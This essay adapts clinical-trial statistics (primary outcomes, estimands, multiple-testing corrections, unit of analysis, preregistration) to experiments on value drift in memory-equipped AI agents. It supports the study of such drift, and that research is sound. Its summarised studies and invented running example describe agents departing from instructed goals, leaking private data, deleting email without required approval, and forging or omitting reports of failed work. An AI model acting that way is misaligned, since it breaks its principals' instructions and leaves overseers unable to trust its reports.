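# Primary outcomes, composite indices and gatekeeping tests in experiments on value drift in AI agents

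## Value drift experiments and the problem of many outcomes

A value drift experiment tests whether an AI agent's values change as the agent gains experience. An agent here is a large language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a file system. Its values are the priorities that show in what it says and does, for example in whether it follows a rule, tells the truth, or protects a client's data. No single measurement covers all of these, so experimenters usually track several values. The more values they track, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to change by chance.

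Clinical trials have long had the same problem, because most diseases affect patients in more than one way. Medical statisticians and regulators addressed it with the primary outcome, which researchers choose before the trial begins and use to decide whether the trial met its aim. They also developed rules for combining several measurements into one composite outcome, and gatekeeping procedures that determine when researchers may test further outcomes. Researchers who design drift experiments can use the same methods, and their choice largely determines what will count as evidence that an agent has drifted.

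### Agents with persistent memory

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for the company's hosted agents, says that by default whatever an agent builds up during a session disappears when the session ends. Persistent memory lets the agent keep information between sessions. Anthropic's version is a store of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent uses ordinary file tools to write notes there, such as a user's preferences, a project's conventions or a mistake to avoid, and to find them again in later sessions. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "experiential memory" for memory that accumulates across separate episodes, such as records of past attempts and the strategies an agent has drawn from them.

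An agent's values can shift without any change to the model itself. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's output as y = π([x; M(x)]), where x is the task, M(x) is the relevant part of memory that the agent retrieves, and π is the model with its trained weights. The weights stay fixed while the memory M grows. Further training can also shift an agent's values, but memory is easier to experiment on, because a copy of the memory folder from a given day, together with the unchanged model, restores the agent as it was that day.

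### What counts as drift

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and their agents, describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers kept talking it into discounts. It set prices to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. The case is weak evidence of drift because there was only one agent and nothing to compare it to, so we can't tell whether its priorities changed over the three weeks or it was just as easy to persuade on the first morning.

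Value drift here means a change over time in the values an agent states or acts on, relative to its own starting point and to a control condition. Published definitions vary. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) studies goal drift, a narrower concept in which an agent departs from its instructed objective under pressure from its surroundings. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studies simulated societies of language-model personas. It compares each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole conversation history, and counts any difference as drift. Strict scoring produced more than twice the drift rate of lenient scoring, at 6.4% versus 2.4% of personas with Gemma-4-E4B and 1.9% versus 0.8% with GPT-4o.

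A drift experiment needs a control as well as a starting point. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, written as the company approached collapse. Violations such as leaked private information accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were growing more sensitive. A running total is also a poor measure of drift because it can only rise. The study therefore took snapshots of the agent's memory after increasing numbers of interactions and put the same test questions to each one, in read-only mode so that testing didn't change the memory. It compared every answer with one from the same model without memory. The rate of violations that came from memory still rose on two synthetic office scenarios, to roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for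 memory designs that search widely through the past, while it stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 for a design that favours recent material. These rates are specific to the chosen questions and don't measure how often violations occur in office work generally.

An empty memory is still an imperfect control, because the two agents differ in how much text they read as well as in what it says. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, therefore added a third condition with neutral memories, which were mundane personal notes that matched the biased ones in format, length and detail. The degradation rate, which measured how often an agent chose worse settings for a professional task, ranged across eight models from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased ones. The researchers counted only the excess over the neutral rate as drift. They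 had tuned the scenarios to provoke the effect, so the gap reflects worst cases.

A comparison by Zhao and colleagues on simulated household tasks shows how much the control can matter. They measured the share of harmful requests that an agent carried out before and after it had stored experience from harmless work. The share rose by 6.7 percentage points for both models, from 21.2% to 27.9% for GPT-4o and from 30.1% to 36.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When they replaced the stored experience with an equal length of additional system instructions, the share was 23.4% for GPT-4o and 26.8% for Claude. Measured against that control, the effect of experience is 4.5 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Claude. Some of this difference is probably noise, but two agents with the same change from their starting points can look quite different when compared with a control.

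### A running example

The experiment used as an example from here on is invented, and so are any results given for it.

An agent history is one independent run of an agent, with its own memory, from its first session to its last. Eighty histories start with the same model, the same instructions and an empty memory. The experimenters randomly assign 40 to each of two arms, and each history lasts 200 sessions. In the work arm, the agent does office tasks and its memory fills with that experience. In the neutral arm, the memory fills with an equal amount of text unrelated to the values under study. Before the first session and after the last, the experimenters give every history the same test situations in read-only mode and score five value dimensions from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning firmer adherence.

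| Value dimension | A test situation of the kind used |
|---|---|
| Keeping a stated rule under pressure | A colleague urges the agent to skip a check that its instructions require |
| Honesty | The agent has to report a task that it failed to finish |
| Privacy | One client asks a question that another client's file would answer |
| Acceptance of correction | A supervisor tells the agent to stop and undo its work |
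| Resistance to flattery | A friendly user wants praise for a poor plan |

These dimensions have precedents in existing research. Saebo and colleagues tested the first by planting comments in a codebase that argued against the agent's instructions. For privacy and flattery, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites benchmarks that test for leakage between domains and for memory-induced sycophancy.

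The sample size in each arm is 40 histories, even though each arm contains 8,000 sessions, because sessions within a history share a memory. If a chance note in session 12 makes an agent careless with client files, the agent may stay careless for the next 188 sessions, and counting those sessions separately would treat the effects of one chance event as 188 independent observations.

### One test, then five

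For privacy alone, the experimenters subtract each history's first score from its last and compare the average change in the two arms. If scores fall by 6 points on average in the work arm and by 1 point in the neutral arm, the gap is 5 points. The null hypothesis is that the content of memory makes no difference to the average change. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The experimenters reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than alpha, the error rate they have agreed to accept, which here is 0.05. The test is two-sided, so it counts gaps in either direction. This is sensible for agents because their values can move in unexpected directions. For example, two of the three models that Saebo and colleagues tested tended to break their instructions in favour of security and privacy.

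A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to detect a real effect. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and it depends on that size and on the number of histories. Effect size is often measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measured how stored details about a user shift a model's reasoning in single answers, found values of d from roughly 0.35 to 0.98. If effects in the running example fell in that range, 40 histories per arm would give a power of about 99% at the top of the range but only about one third at the bottom. Reaching the conventional 80% would require a d of about 0.63. Effects on single answers are only a rough guide to effects over 200 sessions, but the calculation suggests that an experiment of this size could easily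 miss modest drift.

Now test all five dimensions, each at 0.05, and announce drift if any of them gives a p-value below that. Suppose that memory content in fact changes nothing. Each test avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all five avoid it with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses tested together. The experimenters meant to accept a 5% risk, but if the outcomes are independent, the risk is closer to 25%. An agent that grows careless about privacy may well grow careless about rules too, and such correlation between scores lowers the rate towards 5%, but the experimenters can't know how far until they see the data.

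The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same arithmetic in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), where "endpoint" means outcome. It calculates the chance of at least one false finding in the drug's favour as about 7% for three independent outcomes and about 22% for ten. The FDA counts only errors in that direction, which a two-sided test at 0.05 produces 2.5% of the time. If it counted errors in both directions, the chance for ten outcomes would be about 40%.

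Checkpoints, models and conditions also multiply the number of tests. Five dimensions measured at four checkpoints make 20 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. Saebo and colleagues followed three models through three pairs of values under four conditions, which makes 36 curves of violations over time, each based on ten runs. Some of their effects are too large for multiple testing to matter. In one condition, GPT-5 mini was breaking its instruction in every run by the ninth of twelve tasks. Multiple testing is a bigger problem for small effects that appear in only one of many comparisons.

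*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) offers an example, although it studies memory and performance rather than drift. It reports 23 comparisons without a family-wise correction. Four have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. The best known correction, Bonferroni's, divides alpha by the number of tests. The threshold here would be 0.0022, and no result meets it because the smallest p-value is 0.003. Bonferroni is valid under any dependence between tests, though stricter than necessary when they are correlated, so the paper is wrong to defend the omission partly on the ground that the method assumes independence. Its other defence, that the researchers had specified several of the main tests beforehand, is better, but would be stronger if they had also named one as primary.

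### Primary, secondary and exploratory outcomes

Correcting every test makes real effects harder to detect. If the experimenters in the running example split their 0.05 evenly over five dimensions, each test runs at 0.01, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect falls to a bit under 60%. Where possible, regulators prefer to avoid the problem of many outcomes rather than correct for it. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), which regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States drew up together, recommends that a trial should generally have one primary variable, the one that gives the most relevant and convincing evidence on the trial's main objective.

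The FDA's 2022 guidance sorts outcomes into three ranks. The primary outcome, or a small family of them, is the basis for concluding that the study met its objective. Secondary outcomes support that finding or demonstrate further effects, and researchers test them formally once the primary outcome has succeeded. All other outcomes are exploratory. They may suggest hypotheses, but they need no correction because researchers don't base conclusions on them. The FDA wants the overall error rate controlled across the primary and secondary outcomes together. It also advises having few secondary outcomes, since each additional one lowers the chance of demonstrating an effect on any of them.

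The reasons for this order are partly legal. American law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness before a drug goes on sale, and claims from a trial can end up on the drug's label, where doctors rely on them. If a company could choose its best result out of ten after seeing the data, it could often claim a benefit for a drug that does nothing. For this reason, under the FDA's E9 guidance, the protocol should define the primary variable precisely, and redefining it after the researchers know who received which treatment is almost always unacceptable. A single primary outcome also lets researchers calculate how many patients they need to detect an effect on that outcome. Trial statisticians discuss how exact the definition has to be, including how it handles interrupted runs, under the term "estimand".

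The ranking can produce results that look perverse in experiments on agents. Suppose the experimenters choose rule-keeping as the primary outcome and find a p-value of 0.40 for it and 0.01 for resistance to flattery. Under the hierarchy, they have not shown drift, but they have a promising hypothesis about flattery to test in another experiment. Many AI researchers would report the 0.01 as the main finding, and if flattery was one of five dimensions they measured, readers would have no good way to tell how seriously to take it.

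These rules exist mainly to stop drug trials from reporting a benefit that does not exist, but a drift experiment usually looks for a harm, and missing one may be the more serious mistake. Regulators already make this distinction within medicine. E9 states that in tests of a drug's safety "the Type II error is usually of more concern", and the 2022 guidance does not address safety analyses that fall outside the planned tests.

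## What a single primary outcome has to fix in advance

If the experimenters make honesty their primary outcome and write in the plan only that honesty will fall, two careful analysts could test that prediction on the same 80 histories and reach opposite conclusions. They might differ on whether to leave out test questions that agents refused to answer or count each refusal as a failure. They might also differ on whether to compare the work arm with the neutral arm or with its own first day.

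Clinical statisticians close these gaps with an estimand, an exact description of the effect a trial sets out to measure. The standard text is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to E9. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists an estimand's five components as the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint, the summary measure and the intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists, as when a patient switches to another drug. Under the addendum, researchers should settle the estimand before the statistical method. Analysts who start from the data they have tend to settle for a question those data can answer.

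### Population, conditions, variable and summary

In a drug trial, the population is the patients the question concerns. For agents, it is every work history that could start from this model version, with these instructions and tasks of this kind. If all 40 histories in an experiment use the same sequence of 200 tasks, the result applies only to that sequence, and a single odd task in session 30 could produce the whole effect. Drawing each history's tasks separately from a large pool makes the result apply to the pool.

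*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) suggests that the task can affect which traits change, even when the size of the change is nearly the same. Groups of eight copies of one model discussed a budget for 30 rounds, and each copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Compared with copies that had no discussion, the answers moved by an extra 0.917 points when the budget was for community grants and 0.912 when it was for a workforce transition. Extraversion and neuroticism rose with the community grants budget, while agreeableness and openness fell with the workforce transition budget.

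The population being analysed can also shrink without anyone noticing, unless the definition of the estimand states the restriction. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests interventions only on cases where a model first answers a question correctly and then asserts something false under pressure. It defines the estimand as the effect conditional on the model having given in, not the change across all questions.

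The choice of control can decide the result. Zheng's team compared discussion with two controls, no activity and copies writing alone with the same number of model calls. In the grants scenario, discussion produced 0.917 points more drift than no activity (p = 0.0008), but only 0.230 points more than solitary writing (p = 0.143). The claim that conversation changes agents is therefore well supported when the control is no activity, but unproven when it is solitary writing. In the running example, the experimenters want to know whether the content of work experience matters, so they compare work experience with neutral text, as Dabas and colleagues did with neutral memories.

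The variable is the value obtained for each history, here its honesty score after session 200 minus its score before session 1. The plan has to define honesty and the formula that turns scores into drift, which are both large questions in themselves. It also has to name the scorer, which is usually another language model known as the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models mark student essays and found that changing the judge version moved scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The same proportion of the honesty scale would be 13 points. If the judge changed between the first and last tests, every history in both arms would appear to drift. The experimenters can avoid this by saving all the transcripts and having one version of the judge score them together at the end.

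A judge fixed in advance may still score replies differently from most other judges. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding assistants depart from their normal impersonal manner during long sessions. When judges from five model families scored the replies, the average drift was positive for some judges and negative for others.

The last of these choices is the summary measure. Suppose honesty falls by 50 points in four of the 40 work histories and doesn't change in the rest. The average fall is 5 points, the same as if it had fallen by 5 in every history. But the share of histories that fall by more than 10 points would be 10% in the first case and zero in the second. A company that runs thousands of agents may care more about the share, because a few badly changed agents can cause most of the harm.

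### Events that interrupt a history

The FDA addendum describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers use the final measurement whether or not the event occurred. Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what the measurement would have been without the event. A composite variable strategy makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting it as a failure. A while-on-treatment strategy uses measurements up to the event. A principal stratum strategy restricts the question to subjects in whom the event would occur, or to those in whom it would not. Researchers can choose a different strategy for each kind of event.

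When agents run on a company's servers, the provider may change the model during the study. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 hosted model services every hour for over four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a three-month experiment has roughly a one in five chance of at least one change. The rate varied a lot between providers, with none detected at OpenAI, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Some changes are large. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested the Grok 4 website twice, two weeks apart, with the same pseudo-scientific material, and the average rating rose from 33 to 71 with no documented version change. Ratings through the API stayed at 24.8.

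Suppose that by session 120 honesty scores have fallen by 8 points in the work arm and 2 in the neutral arm. The provider then updates the model to a version that makes less use of memory, and by session 200 the falls are 3 and 2 points. A treatment policy strategy uses the session 200 scores and gives a gap of 1 point, which measures drift in the service as customers receive it. A while-on-treatment strategy uses the scores from before the update and gives a gap of 6 points, which measures drift in the original model while it was in use. The second measure suits a study of memory better, but it requires regular tests, because nobody knows when an update will come and the old version may be unavailable afterwards.

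Both strategies also depend on running the two arms side by side. Zheng's team disclose in a footnote that, in the DeepSeek part of their study, they used one model identifier for the runs with discussion and another for the runs without, and did not record the exact versions. Any difference between those conditions could come from the model version.

Compaction is harder, because it is an ordinary part of how agents work. When the accumulated text grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary, which can leave things out. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing on average after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that needed approval before deleting email while tidying an inbox. It deleted email without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction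 and in 30 of 100 afterwards, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the approval rule. Manner seems to survive compaction better than rules do. Across 169 compactions in 57 coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found an average change in manner of −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, within the ±0.08 margin they had set beforehand.

The experimenters could define the work condition as 200 sessions with compaction whenever the software requires it, which would count a forgotten instruction as drift. The addendum allows the same approach in medicine, where a treatment can include a background drug "dosed as required", so that changes in its dose don't count as intercurrent events. Alternatively, the experimenters could ask what would happen if the instructions survived compaction, and approximate this by restating them after each one. Only drift that remained after the reminder would then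 count. In the inbox experiment, restating the instructions reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

Refusals to answer test questions can reverse the direction of the result. Suppose both arms start at 80 with no refusals. At the final test, both still average 80 on the questions they answer, but the work arm refuses 15% of questions and the neutral arm refuses 5%.

| Rule for a refused question | Work arm | Neutral arm | What the experimenters conclude |
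|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 80 | 80 | No difference in honesty |
| Score it 0, as a failure to report | 68 | 76 | Work made agents less honest |
| Score it 100, as declining to mislead | 83 | 81 | Work made agents slightly more honest |

It makes the most sense to score refusals as failures here, because the test asks an agent to report on its own unfinished task, and silence leaves the supervisor uninformed. Such rules can also affect the results of real experiments. Ding and colleagues found that real session histories improved the accuracy of the next tool call on all three models tested. When they scored missing or unreadable calls as zero, the gain stayed positive on all three but was significant on only one.

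The addendum distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, and a crash can involve either. If a power cut stops the test server, the data are missing for a reason unrelated to the agent, and the experimenters can repeat the test from a saved copy. If the agent has filled its memory with so many notes that it can no longer start, the crash is an intercurrent event caused by the agent's experience. Dropping such histories would compare only the work-arm agents that did not crash with nearly all the agents in the neutral arm, a kind of comparison that the addendum warns against. The experimenters could instead give crashed histories the lowest score, which would measure whether agents remain both working and honest. They could also use the last test before the crash, which would measure whether agents stay honest for as long as they work. A crash is weak evidence about honesty, so the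 second rule, together with a count of crashes in each arm, suits this experiment better.

With these choices made, "honesty will fall" has become something the experimenters can test:

| Part of the estimand | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Population | Histories that start from one model version with fixed instructions, an empty memory and tasks drawn from a stated pool |
| Conditions compared | 200 sessions of office work against an equal amount of neutral text, both with ordinary compaction |
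| Variable | Change in honesty score from before session 1 to after session 200, with one judge version for all transcripts |
| Intercurrent events | Provider update or crash caused by the agent: use the last test before it. Refusal: score 0 |
| Summary measure | Difference between the arms in average change |

### Why the history is the unit

At the final test, each agent might answer 50 honesty questions, giving 2,000 replies per arm. These replies are no more independent than the sessions are. Statisticians call the error of treating them as independent pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, describes a single run measured a huge number of times as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

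The size of the error depends on the correlation ρ between replies from the same history. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the average number of replies per history. With n = 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 2,000 replies carry as much information as about 185 independent ones. The true standard error is 3.3 times the one that the analysts calculate. If memory content changes nothing, a test at a nominal 5% will then announce drift about 55% of the time.

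Asking more questions per history barely reduces the variance of the arm's average. In this example, going from 50 questions to 500 would reduce it by about 7%, while doubling the number of histories would halve it. The running example avoids the problem by comparing one change score per history. Regression with clustered standard errors is an alternative, but *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and reports an actual false alarm rate of 8% to 12% with only 11 to 20 clusters.

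If agents talk to each other or share a memory, the whole group becomes the unit of analysis. Zheng and colleagues calculate that treating their eight interacting agents as independent could overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, although in some conditions the correlation among them was around zero. For the workforce scenario, they compared discussion with a condition that had neither discussion nor private briefings. The test on individual agents gave p = 0.002, and an exact test on whole runs gave p = 0.0545, though part of that gap comes from using a different kind of test. With very few runs, an exact test may be unable to reach significance. Comparing three runs with three can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the effect.

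The inbox experiment raises the same issue. Its 100 sessions come from 20 random seeds with five scripted follow-up messages each, so sessions with the same seed may share a summary. Even so, the 30 sessions with deletions must come from at least six seeds, and if six seeds got worse and none improved, p = 0.03. The finding holds up, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if all 100 sessions were independent.

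Experimenters should fix the unit of analysis in advance because readers can rarely tell when it is too small. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, too small a unit leaves the estimate unchanged and only narrows the interval around it. That paper sets its unit as the group of related prompts, but discloses that one set of results uses a smaller unit, with about two and a half times as many observations as its rule allows.

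### Free choices in agent experiments

Researchers still have many decisions to make after settling the estimand and the unit. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 of them in seven groups, from the choice of model to the reporting of results. Several are directly relevant to drift. Researchers can switch memory on or off, clear it between trials, reword the prompt, retry failed responses or redefine the outcome, and stop when they like the result. The published paper need not show that they did any of this.

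Vaccaro demonstrates the consequences with anchoring, the tendency of people to give higher estimates after seeing a high number than after seeing a low one. The simulation ran every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls estimates towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report a consistent human-like bias, or pick other versions and report none.

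Some of this spread may not be arbitrary, since models may differ in how they respond to anchors and some questions may produce more bias than others. Only the outlier rule concerns the analysis of answers already collected. But a reader who sees one of the 2,430 results can't tell where it falls among the others, which is enough for Vaccaro's argument.

The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their plan before collecting data. Under Vaccaro's template, they specify the primary outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect size. If a language model judges the answers, they also specify its exact version and prompt, and how they will handle cases where judges disagree or refuse. They must disclose how many prompts they tried in pilots, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.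 Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but researchers may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer.

Some economists doubt that any of this is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes an undisclosed search easy. This seems right, though researchers could still run the experiment privately, register it afterwards, and falsely attest in the template that data collection has not begun. The risk is smaller for long drift experiments, because 80 histories of 200 sessions cost far more to repeat than a single question.

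The template also asks for the model version and access date. These details help readers notice an update, but researchers still need a rule for data collected after it. Sunkavalli's preregistered study had such a rule for its judges. When a provider withdrew one judge partway through, the plan allowed no substitute, so Sunkavalli kept that judge's complete Portuguese scores and reported no English scores from it.

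### Severe violations that seldom happen

The most worrying form of dishonesty might be forging a report to hide a large loss from a client. If agents do this in 1% of neutral histories and 5% of work histories, an experiment with 40 histories per arm should find about two cases in the work arm and probably none in the neutral arm. Even five cases against none would give p = 0.055 on Fisher's exact test, the usual test for small counts. The experiment would need roughly 280 histories per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no cases in 40 histories would also prove little, since that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

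The FDA faces this problem with deaths in trials of drugs for serious diseases. In its 2022 guidance, it considers some outcomes so important that it would be unreasonable not to collect them, even if few are likely to occur. It suggests including the rare event in a composite primary outcome and also naming it as a planned secondary outcome. Alternatively, researchers can choose a more frequent outcome that also matters as the primary one. Cancer trials often use survival without tumour growth as the primary outcome and overall survival as a secondary outcome.

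Following the first suggestion, the experimenters could make the primary outcome any dishonest report, minor or severe, and test forged reports separately afterwards. The least important events may then determine the result, a danger the FDA also recognises. A hundred small exaggerations could hide that forgeries did not change, or even fell. The separate test for forgeries would still have very little power. Experimenters should therefore publish every severe case in full, whatever the primary result, because a single forged report may be reason enough to stop using an agent.

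Experimenters can also restore an agent from its saved memory and put it in the same tempting situation a thousand times, which they can't do with a patient. This lets them estimate the probability of forgery for each history and compare the 40 estimates in one arm with the 40 in the other, instead of waiting for a handful of forgeries. The estimates hold only for the situation tested, and the sample is still 40 histories per arm.

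### Drift outside the primary outcome

One objection to making honesty the primary outcome is that the study would miss drift in other values. Agents might stay honest but become careless with private data, and the headline result would still be no drift.

Researchers who choose a primary outcome can still measure others. Zheng and colleagues named the personality questionnaire as primary and also tested how far agents conform to a group and how consistently they word their answers. With briefings held fixed, discussion changed both secondary measures in the workforce scenario and neither in the grants scenario. The researchers reported this disagreement and based their main claim on the questionnaire scores, which changed in both scenarios. They named the primary outcome only in the paper, so their case would be stronger if they had registered it in advance. The choice of primary outcome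 can also affect the size of the result. Ding and colleagues' primary analysis uses the five questions closest to coding from a set of 25, and the full set shows less drift on 22 of 23 models.

When honesty is the single primary outcome, experimenters choose the number of histories to detect a change in honesty, so they may miss a smaller change in privacy. If they have good reason to expect drift in either of two values, they can make both primary and divide alpha between them. The FDA accepts this for burn treatments, where either faster healing or less scarring would be a sufficient benefit. If they have no idea which value will drift, they would do better to run an openly exploratory experiment first, then a second one on whichever value changed most. The second experiment needs fresh histories, because the value that changed most in the first probably did so partly by chance.

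## Stated values, actions and omissions as outcomes

The variable in the running example's estimand is the change in honesty score, but very different tests could produce that score. To measure a stated value, the experimenters could ask the agent how important it is to report failed work. To measure an action, they could give it a task it can't finish and see whether it claims success. To measure an omission, they could check what its report leaves out, since an agent can accurately describe the nine files it converted and never mention the tenth.

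### What a change in only one of them would mean

When only an agent's stated value changes, the agent may just have picked up a new way of talking. Ding and colleagues found that drift in coding assistants was concentrated in their tone and self-descriptions, while their tool calls got no worse. Such drift does little harm to people who use the agent for code, but it may do more to people who ask it for advice, because they rely on what it says.

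A change in actions alone is more worrying, because an auditor who interviews the agent will miss it. But actions can change for reasons unrelated to values. An agent might stop reporting small failures because a supervisor asked in session 40 for shorter reports. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty in military planning, where an agent may reorder its priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misread its commander's intent. There is still no agreed criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift.

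Omissions are the hardest to interpret. An agent can only omit an action that it had a duty and an opportunity to take, so experimenters have to define both before they can count omissions. Even then, the agent may have omitted the action because it forgot the duty, misunderstood it or stopped caring about it.

### The stock-trading study

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) scored actions and omissions separately. Each agent managed a fictional firm's portfolio in a simulation that advanced one quarter at a time. Its instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. High-emission shares grew much faster than low-emission ones, so it couldn't do both. The agents ran on four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

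The experiment had four settings:

- **Baseline.** The agent started with no shares, and nothing pushed it away from its goal.
- **Adversarial pressure.** For 30 quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, such as a pension fund's complaint about poor returns. None of them directly told it to change.
- **Goal switching.** The agent had to maximise profit until the firm reached $5 billion in assets, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission shares. It had to notice for itself when the firm reached the target. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the 10 quarters that followed.
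- **Both together.** The researchers added adversarial pressure to those last 10 quarters.

The action score measures what the agent did with the money it had available to invest:

action score = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ is the share of the budget that went into shares suited to the goal, in the baseline run (b) and the evaluated run (e). If the baseline agent put in 80% and the evaluated agent 60%, the score is 0.2. The inaction score measures what the agent failed to sell:

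inaction score = ψ_e − ψ_b,

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio in holdings that conflict with the goal. It applies only after a goal switch, when the agent has unsuitable shares to get rid of. Both scores treat a negative difference as zero. The boundary between them is partly a convention. Leaving money uninvested raised the action score, because the researchers had repeatedly reminded the agents to invest and so treated saving as a choice.

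The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds. Under adversarial pressure, with instructions that simply stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their only one significantly reduced drift in every model. With goal switching, three of the four models drifted substantially despite the stronger wording, but Sonnet's action score stayed at zero in all 240 goal-switching runs.

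Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a goal switch without pressure, Haiku invested in low-emission shares almost as the baseline agent did, so its action score stayed near zero. But the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old high-emission shares it kept. An experimenter using the action score as the primary outcome would therefore report that Haiku hardly drifted, even though the inaction score for the same runs would show drift that grew with experience.

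One score is a share of a budget and the other is a share of a portfolio, so a 0.3 on one isn't equivalent to a 0.3 on the other. The contrast within Haiku still holds, because one score rose and the other barely moved. A bigger concern is that the 20 goal-switching runs for each model all continued a single recorded profit phase, so an odd decision in that recording could affect them all. But the pattern appeared in several models, which makes a fluke in one recording an unlikely explanation.

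At the end of the goal-switching runs, Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state the goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judge, classified the answers as the original goal, the competing goal or a mixture. The answers agreed with the scores, apart from small exceptions. Sonnet agents never stated a drifted goal, while GPT-4o mini agents usually did when the researchers combined goal switching with pressure. But after profit phases of 32 and 64 quarters without pressure, GPT-4o had drifted more than Haiku on both scores and stated a drifted goal less often.

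This agreement doesn't show that self-reports are reliable in general, because the agents could still see the record of their trades and work out the answer from it. An agent that starts a new session with only its notes has less evidence of its own behaviour. Asking about values can also change what the agent does. In one GPT-4o run, the agent restated its goal, noticed the high-emission shares it still held and recommended selling them. Experimenters who want to measure both stated values and actions should ask about values last, or ask a separate copy of the agent with the same memory.

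### Inherited drift and unsold shares

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the task with newer models and 10 seeds per experiment. It tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, the older GPT-4o mini, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters.

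The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, and gave the model that agent's full record as context. Several models continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited record included a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within 10 quarters.

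In that last experiment, most of the other models had identified the right goal. They put each quarter's new money into the right shares but didn't sell the old ones, much as Haiku had done. This time the goals came in the opposite order, low emissions first and then profit, so the unsold shares were the low-emission ones. A preference for profit can't explain both results, though it might explain why Haiku kept its high-emission shares.

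Menon and colleagues used a single score based on the whole portfolio, which does not separate actions from omissions. An agent that inherits $80 million in the wrong shares and keeps them, then receives $20 million and invests all of it correctly, would have a drift score of 0.8 out of 1. Against a faultless baseline, the earlier study's scores for the same agent would be 0 for action and 0.8 for inaction.

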